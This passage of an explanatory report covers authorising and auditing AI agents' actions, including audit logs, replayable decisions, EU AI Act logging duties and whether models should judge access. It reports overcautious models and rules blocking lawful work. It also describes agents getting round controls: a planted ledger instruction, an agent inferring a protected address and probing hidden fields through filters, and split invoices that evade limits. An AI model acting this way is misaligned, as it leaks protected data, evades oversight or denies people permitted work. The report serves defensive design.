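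The company should still keep the agent's summary, labelled as model output. It is good evidence of what the clerk read on her screen, which matters if she acted on it.

### Requests, decisions and effects

A log line such as "pay_invoice 4417, success" combines three separate facts: what the agent requested, what the checkpoint decided and under which rule, and what changed in the accounts. Recording them separately makes it possible to find mismatches.

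| Request | Decision | Effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 4417 | Deny | None | The checkpoint worked |
| Pay 4417 | Permit | None | The payment failed or is still under way |
| Pay 4417 | Deny | Payment | The policy engine was in a log-only mode, or the agent found another route |
| None | None | Payment | A person paid it in the accounting software, or a program bypassed the checkpoint |

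To match these records, the checkpoint gives each call an identifier, and the accounting system stores it with the payment. The model shouldn't choose the identifier, since it could reuse an old one and make a new payment appear to belong to an old approval.

The log should also include refusals. In Surapani and colleagues' calendar example, the checkpoint refuses the salary email and records the proposed call with sensitive details removed, the rule that applied, the untrusted sources behind the call and the outcome. After reviewing this record, the user can confirm the refusal, allow the action once or narrow what the agent may do. Without it, she would have trouble telling a correct refusal from a mistaken one.

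### The record for invoice 4417

The full record could contain the following fields. The checkpoint writes all of them except the approver's signature, which comes from the approval app, and the effect, which comes from the accounting system.

| Field | Entry | Question in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Acting subject | `clerk-0382`, from the token | On whose authority did the agent ask? |
| Agent identity | `invoice-agent`, from the token | Which software made the call? |
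| Delegation | Pay invoice 4417, from the clerk's form | Did she ask for this invoice? |
| Operation and arguments | `pay_invoice`, 4417, €12,400, account ending 3391 | What exactly did the agent propose? |
| Policy version | Owner policy 12, agent policy 5, with a hash of each | Which rules were in force? |
| Decision and reason | Hold; the total exceeds the requester's limit of €5,000 | Why did the payment need approval? |
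| Approver | The finance manager, with her signature and the request she saw | Who released it, and on what information? |
| Effect | Payment 88213 posted; invoice changed from open to paid | Did the money leave, and where did it go? |
| Time | Requested 14:02, approved 16:00, posted 16:00:03 | Was the approval still valid when the payment happened? |

The approver field is the most useful to the auditor. If the approval request included "first payment to this account", the finance manager had the relevant warning. If not, the company has a problem with its approval screen.

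The record still doesn't show where the account number came from. PROV-DM, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium, can describe such histories:

```
payment-88213   wasGeneratedBy      pay-call-71
pay-call-71     used                supplier-register
pay-call-71     used                invoice-file-4417
pay-call-71     wasAssociatedWith   invoice-agent
invoice-agent   actedOnBehalfOf     clerk-0382
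```

The last line is the delegation, so the same graph covers both the origin of the data and the chain of authority. But a task with dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces a very large graph. One remedy Surapani and colleagues discuss is to keep the full history for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. For example, a company could store the whole graph for payments and only a summary for look-ups.

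### What a shared service account hides

If several agents share a service account, the accounting system's entry for invoice 4417 might contain only `agent-service`, the invoice number, the amount and the time. Such an entry wouldn't identify the clerk or the agent, so it wouldn't show whether a €5,000 limit should have applied, and the clerk couldn't use it to prove that a disputed payment wasn't hers.

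An investigator may be able to tell which agent made a payment by matching the times in the accounting log with those in the agents' logs, if few agents were active. But if three agents were paying invoices at 14:02, the times alone won't show which agent made which payment.

Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They consider a call with a valid credential but no traceable person more dangerous than one with no credential, because it passes every formal check. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They infer that accountability may be missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That seems too strong, because the remaining 72% would include any organisation that can trace actions in most of its environments but not all.

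Even with good identities, a company's audit trail may cover only its own systems. If a vendor hosts the accounting software, the company holds the record of the decision and the vendor holds the record of its effect. Surapani and colleagues found reasonable tools for auditing within one organisation but no settled way to correlate logs across several. For now, the company can ask the vendor to store the company's call identifiers and to agree on how long both keep their logs.

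### What a signature proves

Non-repudiation means that a person can't credibly deny having authorised an action. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two forms. The first is showing that the holder of a particular key signed a particular record, which a digital signature can do. The second is showing that the person understood and intended the result, which they regard as an open problem that more cryptography can't solve.

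For the finance manager, the gap is fairly small. She signed a record of one payment, and the company can show what was on her screen. The evidence for the clerk is weaker, because her token proves only that she had logged in and that the agent was acting for her. If she typed "sort out the maintenance bills", no signature can show that she meant this invoice. A form on which she enters the number 4417 gives better evidence.

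### Replaying a decision

An auditor may also want to check that the checkpoint applied its rules correctly. Because ordinary code makes the decision, the auditor can run that code again. This is called replay, and it repeats the decision without repeating the payment.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a checkpoint designed for this. It gives one of three answers:

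1. If any matching rule prohibits the action, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, the answer is review if a matching rule requires a person, if required evidence is missing or unacceptable, or if no rule matches.
3. In all other cases, the answer is allow.

"Review" corresponds to a hold. Evidence counts by type, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved purchase order. The log records the reason a document was rejected, such as its age or a missing signature, so the clerk knows what to fix.

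For a replay to give the same answer, every input to the decision has to be the same, not just the policy version. By January, for example, the clerk might have a limit of €15,000, and the agent's builders might have lowered their cap from €30,000 to €10,000.

| Run for invoice 4417 | Clerk's limit | Agent's cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decision in October | €5,000 | €30,000 | Hold |
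| Replay with the recorded policy and facts | €5,000 | €30,000 | Hold |
| Recorded policy, but today's limit | €15,000 | €30,000 | Permit |
| Today's policy, with the recorded facts | €5,000 | €10,000 | Deny |

An auditor who checked the invoice against the clerk's January limit would get "permit" and might wrongly conclude that the checkpoint had malfunctioned. The log must therefore keep the limit, the invoice's total and its status as they were in October. VeriWeave also uses a small trained model to score evidence, so a replay needs the same version of that model and the same pass mark.

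Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest running old cases under a new policy before it goes live, to list which actions it would newly allow, hold or refuse.

Faramesh is a similar checkpoint from a company of the same name. Its sample record for an email, given in *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), has six entries: a hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the surrounding facts, the decision, the time and the hash of the previous record. Replaying the record with the same inputs gives the original decision, "defer", while a stricter policy or changed facts give "deny". Faramesh converts each request into a standard form before hashing it, so three differently formatted requests for the same email produce the same hash. A payment system needs this too, since 12400 and 12400.00 are the same amount.

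Such a record is compact, but the original facts generally can't be recovered from a hash, so the company has to keep them somewhere else. It can then use the hash to prove that nobody has altered them. A successful replay shows only that the checkpoint followed its rules. If somebody had entered the wrong limit for the clerk, every replay would reproduce the mistake.

### Detecting changes to the log

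VeriWeave links its records with a hash chain. If Rᵢ is record number i and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the hash of each record is

```
hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)
```

SHA256 is a standard function for computing these fingerprints, or hashes. If someone replaces the finance manager's name in record 50, the hashes of that record and every later one no longer match.

But someone with full control of the log could change record 50 and recompute every later hash. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore require a protected copy of the latest hash outside the log, or a signature or secret key that the attacker doesn't have. A company could send the latest hash to its external auditors every evening, which would make any later change to that day's records detectable. Changes made before the hash is sent could still go undetected, and a hash chain can't reveal an event that no system recorded.

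### What the VeriWeave tests covered

The largest test of VeriWeave used 60,000 artificial cases from five fields, including health care and financial services. VeriWeave gave the expected answer in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action that it should have held or refused. The answer key used the same ideas about evidence and review as the software, so these results mainly show that the software works as designed. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed the feature that ties decisions to the right policy version and time, VeriWeave wrongly allowed 6.7% of cases. Removing the evidence check raised this to 28.7%.

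VeriWeave also ran as a working service. It passed all 12 test scenarios and handled another 40,040 requests without a failure. In a run of 110 requests, the average time per request was about 10 milliseconds, including writing the log, and the hash chain was intact afterwards. The tests did not cover an attacker who had taken over the server, its keys or its policies, so the protection against a rewritten log rests on the known properties of hash chains.

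The last test had 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled them independently and agreed on every one. VeriWeave matched their labels in 120 scenarios. The other 30 were actions that both people would have allowed but VeriWeave sent for review. They would have allowed 80 actions in total, so 30 extra reviews is enough to cause real work for approvers. Two general-purpose policy engines, OPA and Cedar, scored the same with equivalent policies, so the cause is probably the cautious rules and not VeriWeave itself.

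A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the two people in 146 cases and also allowed nothing it shouldn't have. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues point out that, unlike VeriWeave, it gives no replayable basis for its answers. An auditor can rerun VeriWeave's rules to see which one applied, but can't check a model's answer that way because the model also generates its stated reason.

### What the EU AI Act requires

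Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be technically capable of automatically logging events throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

Those duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are:

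- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

The rules cover a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from then on. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

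Whether a business agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Annex III covers specified purposes in eight areas, including employment and essential services. An agent that assesses a person's creditworthiness could be covered, but one that pays supplier invoices probably would not be. Surapani and colleagues add that some systems in these areas are exempt because they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but systems that profile people are never exempt.

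Companies that use a high-risk system also have to keep its logs, as far as they control them. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the Act as it stood before the July amendment, sets a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months would be too short if an auditor asked in June about a payment made the previous October.

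Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It doesn't require other companies to record a policy version or an approver. Surapani and colleagues stress that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability, not a particular design. The detailed record for invoice 4417 is therefore a matter of good practice, although it could help a company with a high-risk system demonstrate compliance.

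### Logs as records about staff

The log used to explain a payment also records how people work. It shows when the clerk made each request and how often the checkpoint refused her, and it could show that the finance manager approved a payment four seconds after opening it. For an agent in a personnel department, the logged arguments may include salaries or medical details. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log can also contain token data and the full text of tasks, which makes it attractive to attackers.

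An employer might use another AI system to rate staff from these logs. That system could be high-risk even if the invoice agent is not, because Annex III, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Employment* warns that such monitoring may undermine rights to data protection and privacy. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

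A company can reduce some of this exposure by restricting access to people investigating a particular payment, encrypting sensitive fields separately and deleting details after a set period. It can also store a hash in place of an argument, but a plain hash gives little protection to a value with few possibilities, such as a payment amount. There are only two million amounts between one cent and €20,000, so an ordinary computer can hash them all within seconds and find the match. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this.

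Deletion conflicts with the log's other purposes. Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the company should keep personal details in a separate store and put only their keyed hashes in the chain. It can then delete the details and still verify the chain, but it can no longer replay decisions that involved them. Surapani and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that can show an action was authorised without revealing who authorised it. They say that using such proofs for long delegation chains still needs research, and note that EU data-protection law doesn't specify how little information is enough.

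### Making the record a condition of payment

Even a complete log prevents nothing by itself. Fatmi makes this point about monitoring tools in general, which record an effect after it has happened. A complete log of the clerk's original payment would have shown the €12,400 only after it had left the account. Someone also has to check the log, or software has to raise an alert when a payment has no matching decision.

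The company can have the checkpoint block any payment whose decision it can't record. The accounting system can also write the effect and the payment in one transaction, so that neither exists without the other. In Fatmi's tests on a single computer, recording a decision took a median of 0.71 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that payments through the agent stop whenever the log is unavailable. That seems acceptable for supplier invoices, which are rarely due within the hour.

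## Can a model take any part in the authorisation decision?

So far, ordinary code has decided every request about invoice 4417 by applying rules that people wrote. Code can compare €12,400 with a limit, but it can't tell whether "emergency repair" describes work that the maintenance contract already covers. The finance manager can, if she has time to read the contract. A language model could read it for every invoice. Microsoft and Google have published different views on whether a model's assessment should count towards the decision.

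### Microsoft's reasons for keeping models out

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks an agent's actions before they run. *ADR 0004* (2026), a record of one design decision for the toolkit, bars language models from the step that allows or denies an action. Developers write the rules in structured files or in a policy language such as Cedar.

Fixed rules give the same decision for the same input, so a developer can test a limit with payments of €5,000.00 and €5,000.01 and rely on the result. The toolkit evaluates a policy in under a millisecond, while model-based guards add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A company that uses an outside model for this step also has to decide what happens to its payments when the model's provider is down.

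Experiments give some support to the worry about reproducibility. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden once it has been withdrawn. They ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, three times on the same 160 test cases with different random seeds. It approved 3, 0 and 14 of the 80 forbidden requests, and 57, 41 and 71 of the 80 allowed ones. The larger Qwen3.5-27B was much steadier, with 1, 0 and 2 wrong approvals. A company can reduce this randomness through the model's settings.

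Microsoft acknowledges a drawback in its design, which is that any subtle reasoning about open text has to happen outside enforcement, for instance when people draft policies or review what a policy would have blocked in a trial run. The toolkit therefore can't help with the "emergency repair" unless somebody has written a rule for it.

*AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* makes the stronger claim that authorisation isn't a natural-language problem at all. This is true of the clerk's €5,000 limit but less true of her delegation, because she gives it to the agent in natural language.

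### Google's case for a reasoning engine

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes the access model that Google is moving towards. It argues that fixed policies can't keep up with how quickly a large company changes. Whether an employee needs a document may depend on which customers she is working for this week, and nobody can write a rule for every such case in advance. Agents make the problem worse because they request data far more often than people do, and often have all of their user's permissions.

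Google keeps fixed rules as a minimum, which it calls the floor. In addition to these rules, a reasoning engine evaluates the user, the data and recent behaviour, and returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny or challenge. A challenge is similar to a hold, but the same user can sometimes clear it, for example by touching a security key.

In their main example, an agent called SalesGenie may read sales reports and tries to open a secret strategy document.

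1. The older access check finds that the agent and its user both have valid identities and devices, and lets the request through.
2. The engine finds that the user handles financial-services accounts in one region, and has recently tried to reach other data unrelated to her work.
3. It finds that the document has the highest confidentiality class, and that normally only the strategy and finance teams open it.
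4. A policy requires a matching work assignment for documents in that class. The user has none, so she must confirm that she wanted this access and get approval from the team that owns the data.
5. She fails to do so, and a slower analysis of her recent actions leads the system to restrict her access.

A written rule determines the decision in step 4. AI mainly supplies the facts the rule needs, such as the document's class and the user's assignments. It prepares most of them in advance because there is little time when a request arrives. This narrows the disagreement with Microsoft, whose toolkit could apply the same rule to the same facts.

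But a model that supplies facts can widen access without making the decision. If it mislabels the strategy document as "internal", the rule no longer applies. Similarly, if a rule exempted established suppliers from a check, a model could remove that check from invoice 4417 by labelling an unknown supplier "established". A person should confirm such labels, or the policy should use them only to add checks.

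Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) explain in *Going Beyond Zero* that Google doesn't want the engine to decide everything, because a fully dynamic model is hard to verify in advance. They report that early internal use has improved detection of access abuse, but they give no figures. Valente and Zalewski publish no error rates either. The argument about changing contexts is plausible, but outsiders can't yet tell how often the engine is wrong.

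### Cloudflare's limit on what an engine may judge

In August 2026, the network company Cloudflare proposed a design that could contain such an engine. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock wants to give each agent very little authority so that there is less to judge.

A person defines a template for each kind of task, such as reconciling two ledgers. When a task starts, the system takes the overlap between the template, the authority of the person behind the task and the authority of the agent service, and then applies the data owner's rules. This sets the task's limit, which neither the agent nor a person can raise while the task is running. Anything beyond the limit requires a new task with its own authorisation.

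A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can lower the ceiling further. In Silverlock's example, a nightly agent fetches a payment processor's report, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The original ceiling also allows the agent to contact the processor's support desk. When the agent requests the protected report, the system blocks contact with the support desk before releasing the report. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to send the account history to support, and the system refuses when the agent tries to do so.

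A reasoning engine could work below this ceiling by judging requests that the template allows. Even if it judged wrongly, it could allow no more than the task's remaining authority permits. This limit is strict for invoice 4417, because the clerk's own authority limits the ceiling. On a literal reading, approving the clerk's task couldn't raise its ceiling, so the finance manager would have to start a new task to pay the €12,400.

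Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will also block harmless work. The post contains a worked example but no measurements, so it is unknown how much harmless work they would block.

### Six jobs for a model

Much of the dispute depends on which job the model has.

| Job | Example | Worst direct result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Draft policy | Turn accounting's written rules into Cedar | A wrong rule takes effect because its reviewers missed the error |
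| Supply a fact | Label a supplier "established" | A rule permits a payment that it should have held |
| Raise the risk class | Move an odd-looking €3,200 payment to a class with more checks | Unnecessary checks |
| Ask for approval | Hold that payment for the finance manager | An unnecessary interruption |
| Deny | Refuse the payment | An honest supplier goes unpaid |
| Grant | Release invoice 4417 in the finance manager's place | Money leaves without approval from anyone entitled to give it |

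Raising the risk class, asking for approval and denying can only tighten a decision. A checkpoint can combine the model's answer with the answer from the rules in the same way as it combines an agent policy with the owner policy, by taking the lower of the two (deny < hold < permit):

```
result = min(rules, model)
```

| Answer from the rules | Model: deny | Model: hold | Model: permit |
|---|---|---|---|
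| Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Hold | Deny | Hold | Hold |
| Permit | Deny | Hold | Permit |

The final decision is never more permissive than the one the rules give. Even if an attacker took full control of the model and made it answer "permit" every time, the company would still get the decisions its rules alone would have produced.

This protection disappears once a model can cancel a check. Valente and Zalewski imagine that the engine could one day let users skip the security-key touch when the risk looks low. That would turn a hold into a permit, so the result would no longer be the minimum. Skipping the touch for somebody at their usual desk may be a reasonable trade-off, but it gives the model a small power to grant permission.

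### What a tightening model can still damage

A model that can only make decisions stricter can still refuse legitimate requests. Jing and colleagues measured this with 1,215 requests from public examples for Cedar and a similar system, OpenFGA. Three models judged each request, and the two systems provided the correct answers. They then combined the models so that a request passed only if every model allowed it.

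| Reviewers | Wrong approvals, out of 448 forbidden requests | Correct approvals, out of 767 lawful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding the strong reviewer to the weak one removed 260 wrong approvals and blocked only eight lawful requests. But adding gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built to apply written policies, to the strong reviewer removed one wrong approval and blocked 171 lawful requests, about 23% of those the strong reviewer had approved.

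A model sometimes blocks a request only because it fails to return a usable decision. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed answer in a fixed format, it returned no usable decision in 117 to 124 of 160 cases. Each failure blocked the operation, so a manager who counted only blocked requests could have mistaken the formatting failures for good security. Forcing the output into the right format fixed the problem. Jing and colleagues recommend accepting a change to a guardrail only if the guardrail then blocks the forbidden requests, returns usable decisions, and still allows a list of lawful requests chosen beforehand.

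Attackers can exploit refusals too. A supplier's rival might delay the supplier's payment by placing the words "suspected fraud" in a document the model reads. Many unnecessary holds would also tire the finance manager, who might then approve a bad payment along with the good ones. If accounting raises the limits because it expects the model to catch anything odd, the rules become weaker.

The ordering also assumes that doing nothing is safest. That is usually true for payments, but wrongly refusing to freeze a stolen company card lets the thief keep spending. A model should not be able to veto such emergency operations.

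### Auto mode, a model that grants

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, already lets a model release actions on a large scale. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier, itself a language model, answers many of these prompts instead. A request passes through the following steps:

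1. Fixed rules let harmless tools run, such as those that only read files. Users can add narrow permissions of their own.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without a classifier, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text returned by tools.
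4. A fast first stage either allows the action or flags it. A second stage examines flagged actions more carefully and may allow them after all.
5. The agent gets a reason for each refusal and can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations in step 3 so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. This is the same precaution as ignoring a `risk_level` field in a payment call.

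Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Its published error rates vary widely with the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not.

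| Test | Sample | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' normal use | 10,000 actions | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 actions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 actions | 5.7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, the whole system | 253 actions of both kinds | 81.0% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier saw | 160 actions of both kinds | 70.3% | 31.9% |

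The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues attribute their much higher figures to a different workload and don't claim to contradict Anthropic. Part of the gap arose because agents made changes by editing project files, and the classifier doesn't check those edits. Their test dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. On Apollo's artificial attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

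For payments, the reason for the misses matters more than the exact rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which doesn't clearly cover overwriting the project's history. Anthropic says the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" without checking how much it covers. "Pre-approved" on invoice 4417 is evidence of this kind, although it would come from a tool result, which this classifier doesn't read.

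### Is the classifier better than a person?

Anthropic also compared auto mode's classifier with people. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, changed one permission prompt to request approval for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People refused only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

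This is good evidence that a classifier can beat somebody who clicks through prompts all day. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. A finance manager who reviews ten large payments a day and is accountable for them would presumably do better. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

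In auto mode, the user delegates approvals that she could usually have given herself. Invoice 4417 is different because the clerk has no right to release it, so she can't pass that right to a classifier. A mistaken payment is also harder to undo than a mistaken code change, since a developer can often restore code from the version history, but a company may never recover money from a fraudulent account.

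The accounting department could still trust a classifier, for example by writing a rule that permits payments of up to €20,000 when the classifier doesn't flag them. The authority would then come from accounting, which would in effect have raised the clerk's limit to €20,000 for those payments.

Suppose 200 payments a month exceed somebody's limit and two of them shouldn't go out. If the classifier missed 17%, as in Anthropic's small test, about four bad payments would get through each year, with a combined value of at most about €82,000. The company could compare that with the cost of human review. But an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again, so the classifier may miss far more than 17% of fraudulent payments.

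### Models as judges of access

Tests suggest that models judge requests well when the policy and facts are explicit. Of Jing and colleagues' 1,215 requests, Qwen3.5-27B decided 99.1% correctly, gpt-oss-safeguard 84.2% and Qwen3.5-9B 69.4%. The best model's only wrong approval let a user open a folder because he owned a document inside it. Even its strong results don't justify using it here, because rule engines decide the same requests exactly as the policy is written.

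*LLMAC* (2026) reports 98.5% accuracy and 99.1% precision for a model built to make access decisions. If precision refers to permits, about nine in every thousand permits the model granted were wrong. Both figures come from the project's own test set, whose correct answers were computed.

Cases described in ordinary language are a better test of Google's argument. Jing and colleagues tested eight setups on 160 such cases. Two got every answer right, while another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden requests. People also translated the evidence in these cases, and in 40 more used for development, into structured facts. Ordinary code then reproduced the experts' answer in all 198 cases that had a definite answer under the encoded rules. So the hard part was turning text into facts, and a model could help with that if somebody checks its work.

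Models may be more useful where no official policy exists. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people about whether phone apps should get access to things like their location or contacts. The best of the six models they tested agreed with the majority's choice in 86% of cases. When a model that had been given a user's stated preferences disagreed with that user, on reflection users preferred the model's answer about 49% of the time and rejected it about 42%.

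Some models allowed clearly unnecessary access when the justification sounded plausible. Two of the six granted half the requests they should have refused. Groschupp and colleagues also left deliberate manipulation out of their test, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a supplier who writes text to influence it.

Better evidence can improve a model's judgement. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, which runs a coding agent's command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace and shows a model what changed. The model then decides whether to keep or undo the changes. Seeing the changes matters because the same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

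Caper let harm through in 7.8% of 102 tasks with hidden harmful code, while six existing systems each let it through in at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with harmless code. Each task ran only once per system. Caper switches off outside network access because it can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy. A company can't send €12,400 on trial, but its accounting software could prepare the ledger entry without posting it and show the model which account would receive the money.

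### Letting a model draft the rules

Even Microsoft's design leaves room for a model that helps people write policy. Suppose accounting's handbook contains the rule "Clerks may release invoices within their limit, but new suppliers always need the finance manager." A model might draft:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Invoice)
when {
  resource.total <= context.requester_limit ||
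  !resource.supplier_is_new
};
```

The sign `||` means "or", but the rule needs "and", which Cedar writes as `&&`. The drafted rule would let the clerk pay an established supplier any amount that no other rule forbids. A reviewer might overlook the two characters, but a test with a €12,400 invoice from an established supplier would expose the mistake before the rule took effect. People can test for the model's error here because the rule's text is fixed, whereas a model that judges each payment can make a new error every time.

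A model could also suggest changes to agents' permissions based on how agents use them. Silverlock's Grant Review Loop looks for permissions that nobody uses and refusals that repeatedly stop legitimate work, then sends proposed changes to a policy owner. The post doesn't require a language model for this, but the job would suit one. Approved changes apply only to future tasks. The owner still has to be careful, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency.

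### What evidence would change the argument?

Microsoft's position would be harder to defend if a model made fewer mistakes in approving business requests than the people who normally approve them. A test of this would need attackers who adapt to the model, unclear requests like those in Ji and colleagues' study, and human approvers with a normal workload and real responsibility. It would also have to repeat the cases and include model updates, since stability is one of Microsoft's main concerns.

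Google could strengthen its case by publishing how often its engine misses abuse and how often it challenges honest staff. The most useful comparison would be with fixed rules written by a competent team that had the same facts about users and documents. If those rules caught as much abuse with no more interruptions, the engine's reasoning would add little beyond preparing the facts. If the engine caught many cases that the rules missed, that would be a good reason to let a model hold or deny requests.

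We don't have a figure for how much legitimate work the ceilings and the Trust Ratchet block in Cloudflare's design. A company could measure this by logging the actions these restrictions would block, without blocking them, for a few weeks and asking staff which ones they needed.

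## What can still go wrong when every call is authorised?

Suppose the supplier of invoice 4417 bills the next €12,400 of maintenance work as three invoices, for €4,900, €4,900 and €2,600. The clerk asks the agent to pay them. Her token is valid, every invoice is open, the amounts match the totals on record, and none exceeds €5,000, so the checkpoint permits all three payments. Every component worked as designed, yet the company paid €12,400 without the finance manager's approval, which a single invoice for that amount would have required.

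### Limits on each payment but not on the total

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day, each within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. A more accurate check on individual purchases wouldn't catch this, because it wouldn't add them up. The paper reports no experiments, but this point doesn't depend on any.

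The accounting department could compare the clerk's limit with a running total instead of a single invoice. In its written policy, the condition for permitting a payment would become:

```
context.paid_to_supplier_30_days + resource.total
    <= context.requester_limit
```

The new value is the amount the clerk has released to this supplier in the last 30 days. The checkpoint would hold anything above the limit, as before.

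| Invoice | Already released | Total with this invoice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,900 | €0 | €4,900 | Permit |
| €4,900 | €4,900 | €9,800 | Hold |
| €2,600 | €4,900 | €7,500 | Hold |

The running total has to come from a history that the agent can't edit and that includes payments made through other agents or by hand. If all three calls arrive at the same moment, three separate checks could each read a total of €0 and permit the payment. Millstone and colleagues therefore require that such a rule use one agreed history and that decisions about the same total be made one at a time. The checkpoint also has to count payments that it has permitted but the accounting system has not yet posted.

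The software they released and tested doesn't include such limits. They report that Redpanda's production system does, but give no results for it.

A running total also holds up legitimate payments. If a cleaning company sends the clerk four invoices of €1,500 a month, the fourth is held. Kurady and colleagues list other drawbacks, including storage for the history, extra delay, and clocks that differ between systems. Somebody also has to keep duplicates out of the register, because a supplier entered twice under slightly different names has two totals and in effect twice the limit.

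Sometimes the company already has the right limit but applies it too early. In one of Kurady and colleagues' insurance examples, a manager must review any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so no review is required, but a later one adds $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000. To catch this, the company only needs to repeat the check on the final total.

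Programs can also reduce a figure before it is checked. In another example, an application has four irregularities, and three are enough to require escalation. One program resolves an address mismatch, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third classes a discrepancy as immaterial. Each judgement is defensible, but the final count is one, so nobody senior reviews the case. The remedy is to recount from the original evidence, which is impossible if a program deleted the items it resolved. A recount also helps little if it relies on a similar model that makes the same judgements.

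Surapani and colleagues name aggregation bounds (limits on what an agent's actions add up to) and runtime enforcement as the main unresolved gaps in authorising agents. A permission usually covers one tool or operation, while a total may build up across several systems that don't share a record of the agent's actions. They mainly discuss the aggregation of information, which is harder to add up than money.

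### Working out what the agent may not read

An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem in statistical databases, where a series of harmless-looking queries can expose a protected fact. Database defences, such as adding noise to the answers, don't transfer directly to an agent that combines text from many tools. Such an assistant is also useful largely because it combines sources.

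In four of 1,065 trials in the Redpanda experiment, the agent's answer contained a protected email address it had never received, even with the full checkpoint in place. The agent had inferred the address from a visible name and the organisation's usual format, sometimes while explaining why it would not disclose the address.

In a separate trial, the checkpoint hid the email field but still let the agent filter records by it. The agent counted the addresses containing "@partner" and found two. It then tried "yara" and "singh" and found one match for each. The automatic test recorded no failure, because no complete address had reached the agent or appeared in its answer. One of the two judge models classified the reply as a disclosure of protected information, while the other classified it as revealing only that such data existed.

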